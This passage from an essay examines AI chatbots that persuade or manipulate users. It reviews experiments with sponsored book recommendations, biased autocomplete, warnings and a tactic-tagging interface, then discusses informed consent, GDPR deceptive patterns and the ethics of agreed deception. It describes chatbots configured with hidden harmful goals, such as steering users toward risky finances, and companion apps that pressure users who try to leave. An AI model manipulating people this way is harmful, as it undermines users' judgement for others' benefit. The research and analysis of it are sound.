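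The result may therefore be closer than it looks to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that disclosing a chatbot's intent halved its effect on people's policy views. If the two results do differ, the content of the disclosures is one likely reason. Their disclosure revealed that the chatbot had orders to hide its aim, while a "Sponsored" label reveals only the kind of commercial interest that shoppers see every day.

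The tasks were also different. Someone who becomes suspicious of an argument about public policy can keep her existing opinion, but a suspicious shopper still has to choose a book, and the same chatbot has described all of them. Finally, a rating from 0 to 100 can show a small loss of confidence in an argument, whereas a shopper who becomes slightly less keen on a book may still choose it.

### Warnings that help and warnings that don't

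Warnings seem to offer little protection against AI writing assistants that favour one side of an issue. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. Its suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

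*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two more experiments, with 2,582 participants. People's attitudes again moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and most did not realise it. The researchers warned some participants beforehand and told others afterwards, but their attitudes still shifted, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said to Scientific American that "nothing helped".

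It is hard to be careful when an AI assistant's suggestions are short and arrive in the middle of a sentence. A writer who accepts one makes it part of her own post and may come to see it as her own view. A warning that the assistant may be biased is of limited use if she doesn't know the direction of the bias.

Specific warnings can have more effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, among people who first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that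 party's leading politicians. Warnings about partisan bias reduced persuasion significantly more than a warning about bias in no particular direction. People who received the strongest warning wrote more and argued more.

This warning made people more resistant, but it is doubtful whether it improved their judgement, because ChatGPT had been instructed to be truthful and was defending the consensus among academic economists. Among people who had strongly held a misconception, 34.4 per cent of those who received no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1 per cent of those who received the strongest warning.

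Warnings may work better when people can check the AI's advice against evidence of their own. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias people picked up in a simulated medical task, in which they classified images of tissue samples and could look at each image themselves. The readers in the book experiment couldn't check the chatbot's advice this way because their information about the alternatives came from the chatbot.

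Nudges raise a slightly different problem, because people can often refuse them whether or not anyone has disclosed them. The neutral chatbot nudged people by listing the sponsored book first, which partly tests Bovens's worry that disclosure weakens nudges. The ordering raised sponsored choices only modestly, from the 20 per cent expected by chance to 26.8 per cent. When the researchers disclosed it, 14 of the roughly 122 people who had kept their book gave it up. Most therefore kept their choice, but the disclosure came too late to show whether people who knew about the ordering in advance would have looked further down the list.

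### Pointing out tactics during a conversation

A warning given before a conversation has to be fairly general, because nobody knows yet what the chatbot will write. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026), Kynnedy Smith and colleagues tested an interface that points out manipulative tactics as a chatbot uses them.

The participants, 488 American adults, asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday subject such as managing money. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering the user towards high-risk financial decisions. For about half of the participants, the interface interrupted after the third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged every reply that contained a manipulative tactic. Users who opened a tagged reply could see the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it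 might be affecting them and the hidden goal it might serve.

Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought a related statement was. People without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot promoted, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less. Because the chatbot's goals were harmful, these participants were less likely than those in the ChatGPT experiment to be resisting good advice.

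About 40 per cent of messages from users of the interface contained no pushback, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives. Users more often disputed the advice or asked for something more specific. People can evidently keep their own view without arguing for it, so someone who read only the transcripts would underestimate their resistance. However, the interface lowered users' opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than it lowered their intention to follow its advice.

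Some of the protection may have come from the chatbot, which had instructions to back off when a user resisted. If the tags prompted people to push back early, the chatbot would have put less pressure on them for the rest of the conversation. A more persistent chatbot might have been harder to resist.

The interface also didn't have to detect the tactics, because the chatbot recorded in a plan, before each reply, which tactic it would use. A company manipulating its customers would be unlikely to share its chatbot's plans, so in ordinary use the interface would probably have to identify tactics from the text alone. When Smith and colleagues tried this, two human readers agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. Without a much better detector, a working version would miss tactics and tag honest advice.

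Another risk is that warnings reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot, when the best response may be to leave. Smith and colleagues call an interface with this effect a "protective honeypot". The experiment could not measure how many people would have left, because everyone had to send at least seven messages.

### Signs that people can resist

A provider or regulator could look for several signs that a person was able to resist an influence, though no single measurement can establish this.

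A pause before a decision takes effect helps against short-lived influences, such as curiosity about what a companion chatbot has to add or anxiety caused by a sound. A shop could hold each order for a day and count the cancellations. If cancelling was easy and few customers did it, they probably hadn't bought only because of a passing pressure. A pause is a weaker test of influence on beliefs. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite studies in which a conversation with an AI changed people's attitudes for weeks. An attitude may last that long because the evidence for it was good or because nobody corrected a falsehood.

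An off switch is a good sign if people who want to stop the influence use it. A provider could measure how many of the users who say they want to stop have done so a few minutes later. Stopping also has to be easy, and it wasn't on companion apps that pressured users as soon as they said goodbye. An off switch is almost the only defense against subliminal cues, because people can't resist a cue they don't notice. It prevents further cues but doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones.

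People are also better able to resist if they can easily see what they would choose without the system's help. The neutral chatbot made this comparison possible for whole groups of readers. A shopping app could do the same for one customer by showing her the original descriptions of all five books before she ordered. If she still preferred the recommended book, she would have chosen it with a fair view of the alternatives. If she changed her mind, that would suggest that the chatbot's descriptions had made the difference, but it would not prove that she had been unable to resist them. Good advice also changes what people choose, so a difference between assisted and unassisted choices is a reason to look more closely, not proof of manipulation.

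Finally, a provider could tell people how the system influenced them and ask whether they would make the same choice again. But an influence can persist after it is disclosed, so people who repeat their choice may not endorse it. *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024) describes an experiment in which 504 of 876 participants moved towards a piece of misinformation. After the researchers retracted it, 364 of those 504 still held a shifted opinion. It is unlikely that so many people had considered the retraction and found good reasons to disregard it.

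A debriefing is more informative if people then get a real chance to choose differently. Readers in the book experiment, for example, could have been offered a second choice, at no cost, from the same five books with neutral descriptions. Anyone who still picked the sponsored book would have done so knowing why the other four had sounded dull.

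## What makes consent to influence free and informed

A reader who picks the sponsored book a second time, knowing how the chatbot described the others, accepts the chatbot's influence after the fact. The language app, however, needs the learner's agreement before she has experienced the flashes. A company can easily record that she tapped "I agree", but it is harder to show that she understood what she was agreeing to and could have said no.

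Medical ethics has the most developed account of what free and informed consent requires. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book with Nancy King, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has two meanings. One is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally gives someone permission to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from other people's control. The other is effective consent, which only has to satisfy an institution's rules.

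Consent can be autonomous without being effective, and vice versa. In one example, nineteen-year-old Carol gives a kidney to her twin sister after long discussions with the transplant team. Her decision is fully autonomous, but her consent isn't effective because the legal age for agreeing to surgery in her state is twenty-one. Under a North Carolina statute, by contrast, a patient who hadn't understood the information could still give valid consent by signing a form, as long as a reasonable person would have understood it.

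Tapping "I agree" may give a company only effective consent. Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish authorising something from going along with it. A child punished by the school principal, for example, submits to the punishment without giving permission for it. Similarly, a learner who taps "Continue" because the lesson is on the next screen is going along with the flashes. To authorise them, she has to understand that she is giving the company permission to influence her and is taking some responsibility for the result. Faden and Beauchamp confine their analysis to medicine and research, although they accept that the concept could be broadened.

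The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear action. Consent has to meet every part of this definition, according to *Guidelines 03/2022 on Deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2023) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators.

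The GDPR regulates the use of personal data, not influence. If the language app flashed the same words at everyone and recorded nothing, the GDPR would hardly apply to the flashes. If it timed them using each learner's reaction speed, the company would need a legal basis for using that data, such as consent. Because personalised influence uses personal data, the GDPR will often apply to it. Where it doesn't, its definition of consent is still a useful model.

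### Six conditions

Together, the medical account and the GDPR suggest that consent to an AI influence technique has six conditions: capacity, information, understanding, voluntariness, a specific scope and the ability to withdraw.

*Capacity* is the ability to make a particular decision. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a patient may be competent to agree to a simple, low-risk procedure but not to a complicated, dangerous one, and that the same person may be competent at one time and not at another. A man who can sensibly agree to vocabulary flashes may lack the capacity to agree to cues that make him a bolder investor, especially if a trading app offers them at three in the morning after a heavy loss, when he is least able to decide.

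*Information* covers the technique, its purpose and its possible effects. Some people don't need to be told these things because they already know them. A surgeon having an operation may already understand the procedure, and the engineer who built the flashes could consent to them without any disclosure. Most users know much less, and sometimes the company doesn't know the effects either. If it doesn't know whether the flashes work, it should tell people that.

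Disclosure does not guarantee *understanding*. In an American survey that Faden and Beauchamp discuss, 21 per cent of the public said they did not understand the term "informed consent", and one of the most common answers was that it meant letting the doctor do whatever was necessary or best. An app could check understanding by asking the learner whether she expects to notice each flashed word. If she says yes, she has not understood the disclosure.

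How much understanding consent requires is disputed. Faden and Beauchamp require substantial but not complete understanding. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* objects that this requirement can keep people out of medical research that would probably suit their preferences, and argues that the standard for valid consent should take account of risks and benefits. The objection has some force for AI tools. A rough understanding of the method seems enough for vocabulary flashes, but not for cues that could cost someone their savings.

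*Voluntariness* means that nobody else controls the decision, whether through pressure, trickery or the lack of an acceptable alternative. It is the hardest condition to assess, and most of the arguments below concern it.

*Scope* is what the person has agreed to. Faden and Beauchamp allow both narrow authorisations, for one carefully described procedure, and broad ones, which let someone act within general guidelines. The GDPR favours narrow ones. A learner who agrees to flashes that teach vocabulary hasn't agreed to flashes that make her renew her subscription, but a phrase like "personalised to improve your experience" could cover both.

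Under the GDPR, *withdrawal* must be possible at any time and as easy as giving consent. The EDPB adds that withdrawing should not lead to a worse service. If the learner turned the flashes on with one tap, she should be able to turn them off with one tap and keep the rest of the course. Because the flashes are subliminal, she wouldn't notice if they continued after she switched them off, so she needs some way to check, such as a record she can replay.

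### Consent from a manipulative screen

Suppose the learner agrees to the flashes because the consent screen made her afraid of falling behind her friends. If her agreement is supposed to make the flashes acceptable, we can ask what makes the screen acceptable, since she never agreed to that. The company could add an earlier screen asking for permission to use emotional language in the later one. But the earlier screen might be manipulative too, and would then need another screen to justify it.

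The only way out of this regress is to judge the original request by a standard that doesn't depend on consent. The request has to be persuasion in the ordinary sense, which means it is accurate, openly a request, and easy to turn down.

The EDPB gives fairly concrete examples of what fails this standard, which it calls "deceptive design patterns". These are interfaces that try to push people into unintended, unwilling or potentially harmful decisions about their data, often to the platform's benefit. The EDPB sorts them into six groups, which the French privacy regulator, CNIL, still uses in its *Typology of Deceptive Patterns Practices* (2026). The EDPB wrote about social media, but each group has an equivalent in a request to use an AI influence technique.

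| Group | What the design does | How it might look in the language app |
|---|---|---|
| Overloading | Wears people down with requests, information or options | A request to turn on the flashes before every lesson |
| Skipping | Makes people forget or overlook the issue | Flashes already switched on in a "recommended" setup |
| Stirring | Uses emotion or visual nudges | "Your friends are getting ahead of you!" |
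| Obstructing | Makes it hard to find information or take control | One tap to accept and five to refuse |
| Fickle | Confuses people with an inconsistent or unclear layout | "SmartBoost" on one page, "display effects" on another |
| Left in the dark | Hides information or leaves people unsure what is happening | "Advanced learning cues", with no explanation |

Timing can add to the pressure. The EDPB gives the example of a platform that greets new users with "Hey, a lone wolf, are you?" and urges them to share their location. It thinks such appeals work better in the middle or towards the end of signing up, when people are rushing to finish. It also describes an "Are you sure?" pop-up that appears whenever someone skips an optional question. An app that requests consent after a learner chooses a lesson but before it starts also interrupts someone in a hurry to continue.

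A regulator can inspect a consent screen, but a chatbot that requests consent in conversation can write a different request for each user and answer every hesitation with a new argument. In the book experiment, the share of people who chose sponsored books more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, and there is no obvious reason why requests for consent would be less affected. It is probably safest for the chatbot to stop talking and display a fixed text with two buttons. It could still answer factual questions about the technique, but if the company lets it recommend whether to consent, the chatbot can influence the decision that is meant to authorise its influence.

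### When a nudge spoils consent

No request can be completely free of influence. Patients are more likely to accept an operation if the doctor says that 90 per cent of patients survive than if she says that 10 per cent die. She could give both figures, but *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* points out that she would have to put one of them first, and the order also affects what people choose. The paper compares this to a furniture salesman who truthfully says that 90 per cent of his couches last over five years, choosing those words because he knows they sound better than saying that 10 per cent don't. Almost everyone would agree that the customer has consented to the sale, and if every nudge invalidated consent, hardly anyone would ever have given valid consent to anything.

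So some nudges must be compatible with valid consent, but it is hard to say which. Writers on nudging often propose that a nudge should be easy to resist, be transparent, and neither undermine people's rationality nor exploit their irrationality. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener uses two examples from medicine to argue that a nudge can fail all three conditions without invalidating consent, and can also invalidate consent while meeting all three.

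Kiener adapts a real case in which a patient, Betty, has early cervical cancer but doesn't believe the diagnosis, because she feels well and is prejudiced against her doctor, who is black. Kiener then imagines that Betty has almost unlimited faith in white men from her own religious community, so the doctor sends in a nurse who is one. The nurse tells her only to take the medical evidence seriously and then make up her own mind. She looks at the evidence properly, realises how stubborn she has been and agrees to surgery. Kiener thinks her consent is valid because the evidence persuaded her, even though the nudge was hidden, nearly irresistible and relied on a bias.

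Alan often says in public that people have a duty to volunteer for medical research, but he has never done so. Carl, a researcher with a grudge against him, arranges to appear on the same live television programme and asks him on air to join a trial. Alan sees exactly what Carl is doing, and he has enough experience of interviews to dodge the question, but he is tired and says yes. Kiener thinks this consent is invalid because Carl laid a trap for Alan and broke a researcher's duty not to sabotage people's decisions.

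Kiener concludes that a nudge spoils medical consent if and only if the professional could not justify it to the person giving consent. A justifiable nudge must honour her trust, respect her right to pursue her own idea of a good life, and help her decide without illegitimately controlling her decision. On this view, how easily someone can resist an influence is only a rough guide to whether it spoils consent. Someone struggling with a mortgage may find it impossible to turn down a million pounds for his sofa, but he sells it voluntarily. If the buyer threatens to beat him instead, the sale is not voluntary, even if he would have found the threat easier to resist than the money.

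Both examples seem to count against a test based on awareness and freedom to refuse, since Alan had both and Betty didn't know about the nudge. But both can be challenged. Kiener's view of Betty depends on her having no good reason to resent the arrangement if she found out, and some patients would be furious to learn that the hospital had chosen a nurse by race and religion to influence them. As for Alan, *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* distinguishes a doctor who fails in her duty to benefit a patient from one who lacks the patient's consent. Someone could similarly say that Carl treated Alan badly but that Alan still consented, since he knew what was happening and could have refused.

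Kiener accepts that consent obtained by Carl's methods might count as voluntary in some settings outside medicine. The standard for an AI tool therefore depends heavily on which relationship it resembles. A therapy chatbot that presents itself as caring for its users invites the kind of trust people place in a doctor, so its provider should meet something like the medical standard. For a chatbot that sells couches, the salesman's standard is easier to justify. A language tutor falls at some unsettled point between the two.

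The most useful distinction in Betty's case is between getting someone to consider the evidence and getting her to say yes. A consent screen that keeps both buttons inactive for ten seconds nudges people to read the explanation, while a countdown to the end of a "special offer" nudges them to accept. A company can't defend the countdown by saying that some influence is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. He was bound to bump into some people, but that doesn't excuse bumping his rival on purpose.

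### Making refusal a real option

Even a fairly designed consent screen doesn't make consent free if the user can't realistically refuse. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the leading European case on this problem, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) considered how Facebook's owner, Meta, combined data from Facebook with data about what its users did elsewhere online. Meta's dominance of the social network market raised the question of whether its users could freely consent.

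The CJEU held that a company's dominant position does not in itself prevent users from validly consenting, but is an important factor in deciding whether they consented freely. The company has to prove that they did. Users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data that the service doesn't need, without giving up the service altogether. The company must therefore offer them an equivalent version without that processing, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

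Those last words started a dispute about "consent or pay", in which people either accept advertising based on their behaviour or pay for a version without it. Kuenzler, in *Meta's peculiar acumen*, reads the judgment as allowing dominant social media companies to charge users who refuse. The regulators at the EDPB were more sceptical. Their *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent* (2024) concludes that large platforms would usually fail to obtain valid consent if they offered only those two choices. It advises platforms to consider also offering a free version with advertising based on little or no personal data. Any fee must not be so high that it effectively prevents a free choice.

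The European Commission then took up the issue under another law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to offer a less personalised but equivalent service to people who don't consent. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million over the two-way choice Meta had offered in 2024. In December 2025 it announced that Meta had agreed to give its EU users a choice, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for more limited personalisation.

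The idea of an equivalent alternative is the most useful part of this dispute for influence techniques. The EDPB accepts that a version without behavioural advertising may differ from the original, but only as far as the missing data makes necessary. By the same reasoning, a learner who refuses the flashes should otherwise get the same service, with the same lessons, tutor and price, since leaving the flashes out costs the company nothing.

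The case is harder when the service is funded by the influence. A company might offer a free shopping assistant that earns money by steering people towards sponsored products, and an impartial version for £5 a month. People who can't afford the £5 would have little choice but to accept the steering. A free assistant that showed ordinary advertisements beside impartial advice would give them a reasonable third option.

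Suppose a school requires its pupils to use the language app and sends each of them the consent screen. The screen may be excellent, but the pupils can't easily change schools, and the person who will see their answers may also mark their work. An employee has the same problem if her company introduces an AI coach that uses faint sounds to keep staff alert. The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, as there is in both of these cases.

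A school could improve matters by leaving the flashes off by default, giving pupils who refuse the same lessons and tests, and hiding refusals from teachers. An employer could do the same for its coach. This might work in a large company, but in a team of four everyone will soon know who isn't using the sounds. If refusals can't be kept private, or people who refuse get a worse alternative, the school or employer shouldn't rely on consent and would do better to drop the technique. EU legislators took a similar view of a related technology. Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and makes no exception for those who consent.

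### Consent over time

People usually consent once, at the start, but an AI system may change every few weeks. The learner who agreed to flashed vocabulary in January might find that by June the app chooses words based on her mood, or has learned to flash whatever keeps her practising longest. Her original agreement doesn't cover either change.

It makes more sense to ask the learner again when the technique, its purpose or its likely effects change than to ask after every update. The EDPB lists continual requests among its deceptive patterns because people who are tired of refusing tend to give in, so it also makes sense to leave alone anyone who has refused unless the offer is really different. For a system that keeps learning, the company could ask for broader authorisation with firm limits. The learner might allow the app to vary its wording and timing, but not to use guilt or to sell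 her anything. The company would then have to test regularly that the app was keeping within those limits.

Some companies put consent in their terms of service instead of asking for it. The EDPB holds that consent bundled with the terms isn't freely given, and that an electronic request for consent must be separate from them. Bundled consent also fails on Faden and Beauchamp's account, because nobody can intentionally authorise a term she hasn't read.

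Refusing may also become harder the longer someone uses a system. On the first day, a user of a companion app can turn off its more emotional style without losing anything. A year later, she has told the companion about her divorce and her mother's illness, and without that style it may feel like a different person. She can still turn the style off, but doing so now means losing something she relies on. When the EDPB assesses whether a company has too much power over its users, it considers both lock-in and how much a person relies on the service. If the technique makes people more dependent, a choice that was free at first can gradually become less free.

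Regulators have started to treat this as a design problem. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports that in July 2026 the EU preliminarily found that features of Instagram and Facebook encourage addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults. Letting consent to influence techniques expire would be one partial remedy. If the companion's emotional style switched off every three months, the user would have a few days without it before deciding whether to turn it back on.

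Children are the clearest example of the problem of capacity. The GDPR lets them consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, or from as young as 13 if a member state chooses. These ages are rules for effective consent, like the one in Carol's case, and are a poor guide to what a particular child understands. A bright twelve-year-old may understand revision reminders better than her parents do, but she is much less likely to see why a chatbot that calls itself her best friend discourages her from ending a conversation.

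Parents can consent on a child's behalf, much as a legal representative can for a patient, but that doesn't make the child better able to resist the influence. The wording of a request can also affect children more than adults. The EDPB warns that commands may make children feel obliged to share information, or feel that they need to share it to be popular. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that risks that are tolerable for adults are often considered unacceptable for children.

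Recent measures to protect teenagers have relied more on limiting the product than on improving consent forms. The Brussels Times' *EU says Meta should step up teen protection following historic US fine* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $17 billion and to restrict teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook in about 50 American states and territories. The European Commission responded that it expected proper screen-time tools and effective parental controls in Europe as well.

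### Repairing a consent screen

Suppose the language app shows its consent screen after the learner has paid for the course and chosen a lesson. Each change below fixes a problem with one of the conditions.

| Original version | Repaired version | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Every user sees the screen, including children. | Only adults see it. Children get the ordinary course. | Capacity |
| "Turn on SmartBoost and learn faster!" | "We can flash Spanish words over pictures, too briefly for you to notice. The aim is to help you remember them. We don't know how well this works, and some words may feel familiar without your knowing why." | Information |
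| A link leads to nineteen pages of terms. | A short question asks whether she will notice each word. A wrong answer brings up a clearer explanation. | Understanding |
| A bright "Yes, boost me!" sits above a pale "No, I'd rather fall behind". | "Use flashes" and "Don't use flashes" have the same size and colour. | Voluntariness |
| Refusing locks some of the lessons she has paid for. | Refusing leaves the lessons and the price unchanged. | Voluntariness |
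| Accepting also covers "personalised engagement and partner offers". | Accepting covers vocabulary flashes only. A separate box, left unticked, covers the use of her reaction times. | Scope |
| The off switch is in the settings, under "display effects". | Every lesson has an off switch and a replayable record of the flashes. Consent expires after three months. | Withdrawal |

The repairs depend on each other. The off switch doesn't help a learner who hasn't understood that there is something to switch off, and equal buttons don't make the choice free if pressing one of them locks the lessons. Even with these repairs, a child can lie about her age, and one of the two buttons has to come first, though the company could vary the order. Since the company would have to prove valid consent to any use of a learner's reaction times, it should also keep a copy of the exact screen each learner saw.

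Fewer learners will probably accept on the repaired screen than on the original. If the company responds by having an AI system test hundreds of wordings and keep the one that gets the most acceptances, the system may well end up with wording that again plays on the fear of falling behind, even though nobody asked for it. It would be better to keep the wording that leads the most learners to answer the question about the flashes correctly, whichever button they then choose.

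## Whether consent turns manipulation into persuasion or only permits it

A fair consent screen can show that the learner agreed to the flashes. But the flashes affect her the same way whether or not she agreed, so it isn't obvious what her agreement changes.

On what we can call the *conversion view*, a technique that someone has freely accepted is no longer manipulation. The European Commission writes this way in its Guidelines when it calls the language app "not manipulative" provided the user consents. On the *permission view*, the technique still bypasses the user's judgement just as much, and consent only stops it from wronging her.

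In other settings, consent can either change what an act is or only permit it. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) gives the examples of a visitor who takes home an ornament his host has offered him, and a surgeon who performs a risky experimental operation on a patient who has signed the consent form. Neither seems to do anything wrong. But without consent, the visitor would have been stealing rather than accepting a gift, while the surgeon would still have been performing surgery. Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, similarly says that taking money without permission is stealing, while taking it with permission is borrowing.

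Whether consent turns manipulation into persuasion depends on how manipulation is defined. Theft is by definition taking something without the owner's agreement, so agreement rules it out, whereas surgery is still surgery when the patient agrees. Philosophers have defined manipulation both ways. Under Robert Goodin's 1980 test, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation must be both deceptive and contrary to the "putative will" of the people subject to it, so nobody can manipulate a willing target. For Klenk, it depends on whether the influencer chose his method because it might reveal reasons, and the target's agreement doesn't change why he chose it.

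The law firm Wiggin reads the Guidelines more loosely, treating the user's consent as one of several factors that affect where a system falls between manipulation and lawful persuasion. On that reading, consent would turn manipulation into persuasion only by degree.

### Magic shows and hypnosis

A magician looks at his left hand so that the audience will look there too, while his right hand pockets the coin. The audience have paid to be fooled, and they don't notice the trick as it happens.

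Many people would say that the interrogator looking for the bomb should have used an honest method if one would have worked, but nobody thinks that about the magician. His misdirection, like a feint in football, doesn't seem wrong at all.

This seems to favour the conversion view, but permission can also remove a wrong completely. Parmer (2024) points out in *Manipulation in Work and Play* that the rules of boxing permit knocking an opponent out, even though knocking people out is wrong unless something special justifies it. Parmer thinks the same is true of a basketball player who psychs out her opponent. The magic show doesn't help us choose between the views, because both imply that the magician has done nothing wrong.

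Hypnosis is a harder case for the conversion view. Suppose a smoker asks a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgusting to her. While she is hypnotized, he tells her that they taste of burnt rubber, and the next morning they do. This is a thought experiment, since popular accounts exaggerate the power of hypnosis, as they do with subliminal messages. If her brother had secretly arranged the same session, most people would say that he had manipulated her, even though the process would have been the same. Someone who classifies influences by how they work should put both sessions in the same class, but someone who thinks manipulation means working against a person's will should put them in different classes.

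On either view, the smoker's consent has limits. Um compares consenting to be deceived with playing poker. Players give up their right not to be deceived about each other's cards, but not about whether someone has an extra card up his sleeve. The smoker agreed only to suggestions about cigarettes, so if the hypnotist also suggests that she book six more sessions, she can complain that he manipulated her.

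Parmer's account handles this less well. He compares consent to letting someone into your house. If the guest breaks down the door, you can complain about the damage but not about trespass. Similarly, a negotiator whose opponent shames him with a secret from his past can complain about the breach of privacy but not about manipulation, because he gave up that complaint altogether by negotiating. This may be true of cut-throat business deals, but it would be a bad rule for a smoker who wanted help with one habit.

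### Agreeing to be deceived

Placebo researchers often need people to believe something false, because the effect they are studying depends on what people expect. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, proposed a compromise called *authorised deception*. The consent form tells people that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study and will explain everything at the end, but it doesn't reveal which parts. It also says that an independent ethics committee has checked that the form describes the major risks and benefits accurately.

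Warning participants about possible deception could make them suspicious and spoil the results, but Miller and colleagues cite two early experiments in which this didn't happen. In one, students expected painful electric shocks that never came. Telling them beforehand that psychologists occasionally use deception made no difference to their anxiety, pulse or breathing. In the other, 68 students read trial transcripts and judged who was responsible for a rape, and the researchers misinformed some of them about the verdict. Warning half the students that they might be "purposefully misinformed" did not change their judgements. But all these participants were psychology students, who may expect deception even without a warning.

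Martin and Katz tested the full warning on placebo pain relief in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*. They told 40 adults, mostly undergraduates, that the study was testing a new anaesthetic cream called Alevocaine, which was really moisturiser. A random half received a consent form with the warning added. Participants then rated the pain of heat applied to two patches of skin on the forearm, one with Alevocaine and one with a "control cream" (the same moisturiser). For several trials the experimenter secretly lowered the heat on the Alevocaine patch to make the cream seem to work. In the final trial both patches received the same heat.

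| | Warned (20 people) | Not warned (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain relief from the fake cream, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 1.05 points | 1.40 points |
| Wondered whether the drug was real | 9 | 7 |
| Refused to take part, or withdrew their data afterwards | 0 | 0 |
| Said afterwards that they would rather be warned | 19 | 3 |

The placebo worked in both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Martin and Katz conclude that the warning does not affect the size of the placebo effect, but a sample of 40 people is too small to show this. Their published averages and standard deviations imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.6 points less relief with the warning to 0.9 points more, so the warning could have halved the effect without the experiment detecting it.

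The preferences are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people mostly approved of whichever procedure they had been through. Nearly everyone who had been warned was glad of it, and 13 of the 19 felt clearly about it, some saying they would otherwise have been angry or felt cheated. But 17 of the 20 who hadn't been warned were content with that, and ten of them thought a warning would have biased their answers.

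The experiment does help decide between the two views. Eleven of the warned participants never wondered whether Alevocaine was a real drug. The experimenter had deliberately given them a false belief, which is deception whether or not they agreed to it. Um would say that deceiving people who have waived their right not to be deceived need not be *dishonest*. So consent can change the moral character of the act, but the act is still deception, as the permission view implies.

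Miller and colleagues also treat authorised deception as something to avoid where possible. They want an ethics committee to confirm that the study needs it, and they would keep a patient's own doctor from carrying it out, because deception is hard to reconcile with the trust between doctor and patient. These precautions would make little sense if consent had turned the deception into honest communication.

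It is unclear how much these participants agree to. Justman (2013), in *Deceit and Transparency in Placebo Research*, accepts only that such consent may be informed "in some narrow sense of the word". *Placebo response mitigation with a participant-focused psychoeducational procedure* describes a two-week trial in which researchers told psychiatric patients that they each had a 50 per cent chance of receiving an experimental antidepressant, but gave them all a placebo. The consent form disclosed that the study involved some deception, but a patient hoping for treatment could easily have assumed that the deception concerned something less important than her chance of getting the drug.

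Um thinks this sort of general consent is too vague, and suggests naming the subject of the deception without revealing its content. For example, researchers could tell people that they might be deceived about how effective a pill is but not about anything else. Some people would then refuse, but their consent to a vaguer form would have meant the least.

### Binding a later self

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Psychiatrists use his Latin name in the term "Ulysses contract", an arrangement in which a patient asks in advance for treatment she expects to refuse when she is ill.

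A smoker might want something similar from an app. On Sunday she tells it to keep playing its faint, unpleasant sounds whenever she is near a tobacconist, even if she later orders it to stop, and on Thursday night she gives that order.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related case in which Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. Many people would say that he was right to do it but that an honest method would have been better. One explanation is that he reduces Tonya's autonomy for a while but increases it overall. The encyclopedia reports Massimo Renzo's objection that Irving still imposes a goal on her, even though it is her own, because he doesn't leave her free to choose whether to pursue it.

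Tonya never asked for Irving's help. If she had told him beforehand to do whatever it took, Renzo's objection would be weaker, but by the time Irving acted she might be telling him to leave her alone. If her earlier agreement still counts, the conversion view oddly implies that Irving's tactics are not manipulation, even though they work on her mind against her present wishes. On the permission view, he is manipulating her, and the question is whether she has withdrawn her permission.

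Usually she has. A person can change her mind for good reasons, and the smoker may have decided on Thursday that the sounds are making her miserable. Odysseus is an exception because the song had taken away his judgement, obeying him would have killed him, and he would recover his judgement once the ship had passed. A craving is much less extreme, so if she had agreed to it on Sunday, the app could reasonably wait ten minutes and then obey. If the app relies on her consent to use her location, the GDPR lets her withdraw that consent at any time, whatever she promised on Sunday.

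These cases are easier because the later self knows there is something to object to. Someone who agreed in January to cues she can't notice may have forgotten about them by June, and then we can infer nothing from her silence. We also can't infer much from her satisfaction if the technique has changed what she wants. A man who agreed to cues that made him more devoted to his job might be delighted with the result, but the cues could also have produced his delight.

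### Whether an unseen cue can persuade

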